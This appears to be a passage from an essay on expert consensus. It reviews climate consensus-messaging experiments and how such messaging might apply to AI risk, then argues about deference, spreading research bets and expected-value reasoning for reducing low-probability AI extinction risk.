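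Experiments suggest that making experts seem divided can weaken public support for policy. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that even modest scientific dissent had this effect. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments that used misinformation such as a discredited petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, with 755 Americans, people who saw the misinformation gave lower estimates of scientific agreement, worried less and were less willing to support action than those who did a neutral task. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the smaller experiment, with 207 people. Neither sample was representative, and the larger one leaned liberal and highly educated, so its members should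 have been hard to mislead on this subject.

The equivalent mistake in AI would be to conclude that experts agree on nothing because they disagree widely about how likely extinction is. That would overlook the fact that 70% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. Quoting one famous pessimist and one famous sceptic would be enough to create this false impression, even without a forged petition.

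### Telling the public what experts think

If false claims of dissent do harm, telling people about real agreement might undo that harm. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on climate change. They often use the "gateway belief" model, in which learning that scientists agree changes what people believe, which changes how much they worry and then what they support.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) assigned some of its 10,527 participants to read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, participants underestimated that figure by an average of 12 percentage points. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the message moved the average answer by half the typical spread of answers.

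| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change and its human causes | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 (could be zero) |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message scored higher than about 68% of those who didn't. With an effect of 0.10, that falls to 54%. People learned the number, but it hardly changed anything else. Adding that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis made no further difference. The message had more effect on people who trusted climate scientists less or leaned to the right, which is evidence against the fear that it polarises people. However, the participants were volunteers, and 68% had a university degree.

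Two earlier meta-analyses found much the same pattern. The effect was 0.56 on estimates of scientific agreement and about 0.1 on attitudes. One of them, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

In *Beyond counting climate consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues doubt that the publicity campaigns have succeeded. They argue that repeating a minimal claim such as "humans cause global warming" distracts from more urgent questions about values and policy. The small effects on policy support fit their argument. Two people can accept the 97% figure and still disagree about a carbon tax, because the figure contains no information about who should pay it.

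#### A consensus message about AI

The closest experiments on AI concern its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The effects were indirect. The messages led people to see more agreement among scientists, which made them more hopeful and gave them more favourable beliefs, and these in turn increased support. It's hard to say whether a message about danger would work the same way, since it would presumably produce fear instead of hope.

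No published experiment seems to have told people what share of experts see a serious risk from AI and then measured their response. Studies of how people respond to arguments about the risk are a poor substitute, and the two described here didn't tell participants that experts agreed. At the Harvard talk studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of those who had known little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Self-described experts were the only group in which every change was downward, but there were very few of them. The short readings tested in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had no clear effect on AI experts.

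An honest message about AI would also have a weaker number to report than climate campaigners' "97%", which is higher than most people expect. In a 2023 survey, 58% of the researchers who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. People who had assumed that nearly every expert was worried might become less concerned on hearing this. They would also learn that the other 42% put the chance below 5%, and Aklin and Urpelainen's result suggests that audiences notice dissent. Campaigners worried about extinction therefore have an incentive to say "experts agree" when only a modest majority does, much as the geneticists did in 1956. If listeners later learn the real number, they may trust the next claim less.

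### Whether agreement should set priorities

Some people want more expert consensus in AI, provided it is real. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that the field lacks ways to form a consensus and that its largest conference should start pilot projects modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, presents the survey panel's views on which risks matter most and who is responsible for dealing with them.

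Deferring to a group of experts saves a lot of effort and corrects individual mistakes. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. A legislator with no background in machine learning would usually do worse by picking the expert who sounded most convincing.

John Stuart Mill thought we need dissenters both to correct our wrong views and to justify our right ones. Miriam Solomon, whose work Miller discusses, argues that scientists should spread themselves across rival theories in proportion to each theory's success, and should all agree only when one theory has all the successes. By that standard, alignment researchers should not all agree on a method, because none has yet worked on a system far more capable than people. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe how people who overrate their own judgement can help everyone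 else. These people act on their own evidence instead of copying others, which reveals that evidence to those who come later.

Spreading bets can make sense even if experts agree on the best approach and are right about it. Suppose three approaches to alignment have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of working if each gets a third of the money, and that each succeeds or fails independently. Giving all the money to the best one raises its chance to 40%, because extra funding helps less and less. Splitting the money gives a chance of

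1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 50%

that at least one works. A funder can accept the majority's ranking and still support the approach in third place. I think deference is therefore a better guide to what is probably true than to where the next dollar should go.

#### Acting on a risk most experts think is low

Someone deciding whether to act on a danger needs to know how likely it is, what is at stake, and what a response would achieve. Suppose every expert agrees that the chance of a disaster killing all 8 billion people is only 1%, and that a measure costing $100 billion would cut this to 0.9%.

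Expected lives saved = 0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million

Cost per expected life saved = $100 billion ÷ 8 million = $12,500

Regulators in rich countries often accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life they save, so this measure would be a bargain. Experts could all agree that the disaster is very unlikely and still have a strong reason to support the measure. With a limit of $10 million per life, it would be worth its cost even if the chance of disaster were only about 1 in 80,000. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 300 times that.

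The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth. A slowdown that let a less careful developer take the lead might increase the risk, and the expected number of lives saved would then be negative whatever the original probability was. AI Impacts and others running similar surveys have mostly asked experts how large the risk is. A legislator choosing between two bills would learn more by asking experts how much each bill would change the risk.
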